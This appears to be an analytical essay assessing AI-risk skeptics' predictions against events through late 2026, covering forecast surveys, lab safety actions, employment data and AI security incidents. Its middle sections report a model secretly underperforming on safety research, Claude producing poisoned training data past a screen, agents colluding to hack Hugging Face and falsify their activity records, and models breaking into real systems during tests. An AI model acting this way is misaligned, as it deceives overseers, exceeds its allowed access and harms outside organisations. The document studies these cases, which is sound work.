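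The ranking is more useful than the grades, because experts who grade harshly can still tell which companies are doing better. The institute also gave xAI an F, although Musk had been one of its largest early donors. But companies earn credit for disclosure, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's pauses and the Hugging Face hack.

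### Sincere belief or indifference

Most of these actions would make sense whether or not the company believes the argument. The table sorts them by whether they better fit a company that believes it or one that doesn't.

| Action | Fits better | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI holds back its largest training run | Belief | It gave up research time to learn whether its models were aligned |
| OpenAI lets outside groups assess it from inside | Belief | They may find and publish faults, before any law requires it |
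| Anthropic endorses SB 53 and funds supporters of AI rules | Belief | It spent money on rules that would bind it too |
| OpenAI refuses chips to its Superalignment team | Indifference | The team existed to solve the problem OpenAI called urgent |
| xAI builds no meaningful safety team | Indifference | Its founder has warned about AI for years |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Both | Fear of crime and lawsuits would be enough |
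| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Both | A believer might fear losing to a worse rival, and a cynic might want to avoid the cost |
| Companies sign the White House accord | Both | Even Nvidia signed |

The same company can act on what it says at one time and not at another. OpenAI gave its alignment team too few chips in 2023 and 2024, then held back its largest training run in 2026. Its leaders may have become more worried in between, or the hack may have made carelessness riskier for the company. A pause before the next accident, when no regulator or court was watching, would be stronger evidence that they believe what they say.

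## What events since 2023 show about the skeptics' predictions

Skeptics have claimed that powerful AI is far off, that nobody can usefully study its dangers in advance, that failures are easy to prevent, and that human institutions will slow everything down. Events since 2023 have settled some parts of these claims but not others.

### Milestones that came early, and some still missing

The 2023 AI Impacts survey is a useful record of what the field expected, because many of its questions described a task precisely enough to check. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how soon AI would be able to do 39 different tasks. A task counted as feasible once a top lab with ample resources could get AI to do it in under a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. The researchers gave 33 of the tasks at least an even chance of reaching that point within ten years. These are some of the harder ones:

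| Task for AI | Even chance by | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Done |
| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 | Many proofs, but unclear whether AI can also choose the theorems |
| Run a study and write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference | 2042 | Partly done: a workshop accepted one |
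| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | No known case |
| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software | 2033 | Almost certainly feasible |

The mathematics forecast was the least accurate. Grace and colleagues reported that researchers in 2023 expected to wait 27 years for AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours.

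Under the survey's definition, AI must solve the problem without further human input, so this case is arguable. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen it. Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof doesn't clearly qualify either. A better example is the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found the counterexample that settles it, and Anthropic posted the paper on 2 December. So AI reached the milestone about 24 years earlier than forecast.

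Researchers expected AI to be able to do 33 of the tasks within ten years, and they expected the security flaw task to come last among them. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. People ran those audits, and the report doesn't show that AI wrote the fixes alone, but repairing a known flaw is usually easier than finding it.

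This comparison is biased toward tasks that AI completed earlier than forecast. A task forecast for 2050 can't be late in 2026, so the distant forecasts can so far only have been too pessimistic or remain untested. Earlier surveys show more fairly how often researchers expect too much. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those in their 2016 survey, and by 2023 the expected dates for 15 of them had moved later. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that researchers once expected AI to work out the physical laws of a virtual world in 2026. By 2023 they expected this in 2035.

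Some people who worry about AI also expected it too soon. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted when AI would surpass the best engineers at the leading labs. FutureSearch, which contributed to the forecast, reports that by January 2026 two of the forecasters had postponed their median dates to late 2029 and early 2032.

Progress then sped up again. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, predicted whether AI would do each of ten tasks by the end of the year. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%, so she expected about five successes in all. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), her blog, she scored them on 13 August:

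- **Clearly done:** finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.
- **Probably done:** making a simple visual novel, and doing the mathematics for a paper in a top journal.
- **Unclear:** organising a child's birthday party.
- **Not done:** organising a wedding, making a coherent four-minute film, making a longer film of festival quality, designing an excellent ten-hour text game, and playing a new strategy game as well as a top player with 50 hours' practice.

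Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected, although people she respected had told her in January that her forecasts were too bold. She also notes that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI. This fits Mitchell's description of AI's intelligence as "jagged" and Marcus's point that AI does best where a computer can check the answer, as Lean can for mathematical proofs but no equivalent program can for wedding planning.

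### What this means for the claim that AI is far off

Researchers disagreed so much in 2023 that no single year represents expert opinion. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Answers also depended on how the question was worded. Researchers asked to name a year gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years gave it an even chance within 34 years.

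The forecast for the famous mathematical problem was wrong by more than this difference in wording. That one forecast shows that experts can badly overestimate how long a particular achievement will take, but not that they are equally wrong about AI that can do everything.

Some of the skeptics' forecasts have held up. None of the researchers in Etzioni's 2016 survey expected superintelligence within ten years, and ten years later nobody has built it. Most expected it to take more than 25 years, a forecast nobody can confirm until 2041.

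Ng's and Brooks's predictions of a much longer wait for AGI look harder to defend. Ng saw no realistic path from the research of 2015 to general intelligence, but today's models grew out of the same work on neural networks. In 2017 Brooks thought no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first class. By May 2026 AI was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, according to Chan and colleagues. Both men could still be right about AGI itself, which may need an idea that nobody has had. But anyone who still expects AGI to take centuries has to explain why so many of the intermediate steps took years.

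### What safety researchers can now study

LeCun's turbojet comparison implied that useful safety work had to wait until there was a machine to test. Researchers can now run controlled experiments on machines that lie, cheat on tests and break into computers.

OpenAI gave its model GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work to make AI more capable. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, the company reported that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the task was described as safety research and 16% when it was described as capabilities work. Astra did not disclose that it was doing worse work. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. An earlier model showed essentially no gap. Nobody could have discovered this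 behavior in 2015, and it matters for any plan to have AI do alignment research.

Other researchers attack safety measures to find out where they fail. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen but make a small model misaligned. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts, mostly by writing fiction and role-play. Developers can use that result to improve their screens now, whatever they believe about superintelligence.

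These experiments support part of LeCun's objection, because they needed real models. They also undermine the advice to wait, because the models arrived before anyone had reliable ways to control them. Chan and colleagues write that the problem of using AI systems to reliably oversee other AI systems is still unsolved, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

The research has barely addressed at least two questions about superintelligence. One is whether a method that works when people can check a model's answers will still work when they can't. The other is whether a system that behaves well while people can switch it off would still behave well if they couldn't. Researchers can imitate both situations on a small scale, for example by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. But to fully test the second, they would have to give up control of a very capable system, and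 they might not be able to regain it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two METR employees, including Cotra, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent coordinated by assigning work to others.

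Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They looked for another way to pass, and soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the hacking the tasks required. But they believed that an automated scorer would also read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat.

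Some details are more worrying than the motive. Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it lay outside their task. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, which human overseers depend on. They succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, always on a small scale.

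The investigation had limits. The transcripts were so long that the team left much of the reading to AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise. The team did not study the related incidents inside OpenAI's own systems.

### The incidents Anthropic disclosed

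OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

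On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a different kind of case, in which Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In both sets of tests, the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking so that testers could measure what the models could do.

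On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in by one of its models, an early version of Opus 4.6. It had happened in January, six months before the Hugging Face hack, and the first search had missed it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other break-ins.

The models in these four cases were told they were in a simulation. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* says the company was most concerned about Mythos 5. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

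### Early loss of control or careless testing

Cotra called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last one. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos thought it was "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and that ordinary security principles would still decide the outcome. LeCun expressed the same view more bluntly, claiming that the hack was totally preventable.

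The careless-testing explanation accounts for much of what happened. OpenAI's agents should not have been able to reach one another or the internet, or been given impossible tasks. Anthropic's models had been told, wrongly, that nothing they attacked was real. Better tests would probably have prevented all of these break-ins.

But poor containment explains how an agent got out, and the risk argument is mainly about what the agent does next. OpenAI's agents knew they were going beyond their task. In the British test, the model was supposed to have internet access, so a leaky test environment can't explain that case. Both cases support premise 2 (nothing guarantees that AI will do what its makers intend).

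The agents' behaviour also resembled instrumental convergence. Nobody gave them the goal of forming a group, breaking into a company or falsifying records. They did so because these actions seemed useful for getting a good score. The median researcher in the 2023 survey thought that taking actions to gain power was the one trait AI systems would probably still lack in 2043. It is debatable whether the agents were seeking power or only information, but the distinction probably mattered little to most people at Hugging Face.

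The incidents are much weaker evidence for premise 3 (a failure could be catastrophic and irreversible). The attack faded as the agents' runs ended, and there is no sign that the agents tried to survive beyond the test. The incidents also caused little economic damage. People who expect institutions to catch failures in time can fairly say that this happened, though Anthropic took about eight months to find its January case.

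Research into the causes could help decide between the two readings. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse. If the behaviour came from a few badly designed tasks, developers can fix them, but if it came from rewarding agents for success on hard tasks in general, the cause is the same kind of training that makes the agents useful.

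### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI was writing most of the lab's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

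Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, sounded more impressed a month later. In an interview reported by The News International on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Both accounts can be true. If each improvement takes twice as much research effort as the one before, and AI help doubles the lab's effective workforce each time, progress would continue at the same speed. Much of that progress would be due to AI, because without it the lab would have slowed down. This is the case where r, the returns to research effort, equals 1. The situation may also have changed in November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing the company's products as favorably as he could.

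DeepMind's report supports Chollet's argument that speeding up one part of research makes another part the bottleneck. It is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, unless Anthropic's experience differs from Google's. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish in hours or days. They also cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028. A steady rate of progress in October 2026 therefore doesn't rule out a later intelligence explosion, but it is evidence that automating most coding is not enough to start one.

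### Jobs and the pace of institutions

The "normal technology" view holds that institutions determine how fast AI changes society. If so, employment should change much more slowly than benchmark scores, as it has so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford found in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. The Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure.

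These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but they would also be expected if AI were too unreliable to replace most workers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to find jobs that AI can already do well and see whether employers still hesitate to use it.

The results also complicate the case for working on nearer problems first. In 2016 Ng called job losses a more pressing concern than evil AI. Ten years later, those losses are still hard to find in national statistics, while AI agents have already broken into companies without permission. This shows that it's hard to predict which of AI's problems will come first, though it doesn't make extinction more likely than unemployment.

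Slow effects on employment say little about loss of control, because an AI system can attack a company that never adopted it.

### Which skeptics changed their minds

| Skeptic | What changed by late 2026 | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| François Chollet | Shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to five | Rejects an intelligence explosion |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Expects people to use superintelligence within a few years | Finds the industry's talk of doom surprising |
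| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Expect turbulence and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it | Think institutions, more than capability, set the pace |
| Gary Marcus | Lost faith in the US government and leaned towards a boycott | Doubts that AI will kill everyone or that current methods can be trusted |
| Yann LeCun | Little | Has "zero concerns" about incidents like the Hugging Face hack |
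| Jensen Huang | Little | Calls the end of humanity "complete nonsense" |

The skeptics have changed their views most on premise 1 (that AI far more capable than people may come soon), where the evidence has also changed most. Chollet revised his forecast in 2025, before the break-ins, because of what models could do. None of these seven people is known to have accepted the extinction argument because of the events of 2026. The clearest convert is a politician, Ted Cruz, who first suspected that the warnings were a business tactic and later called the risk "scary as hell".

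LeCun and Huang may have kept their views because the break-ins don't bear on their main reasons for holding them. LeCun expects a different kind of AI to replace today's models, so he can learn little from their misbehaviour about the machines he wants to build. Huang suspected that companies were raising alarm about hacking to sell security products, and a successful hack doesn't disprove that. Marcus had always expected unreliable systems to cause harm, so he could count the break-ins as support for his view.

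Narayanan and Kapoor have done more to make their position testable, since better results in their trials of AI-written research papers would count against it. Chan and colleagues report that an AI-written paper has already passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, but workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference.
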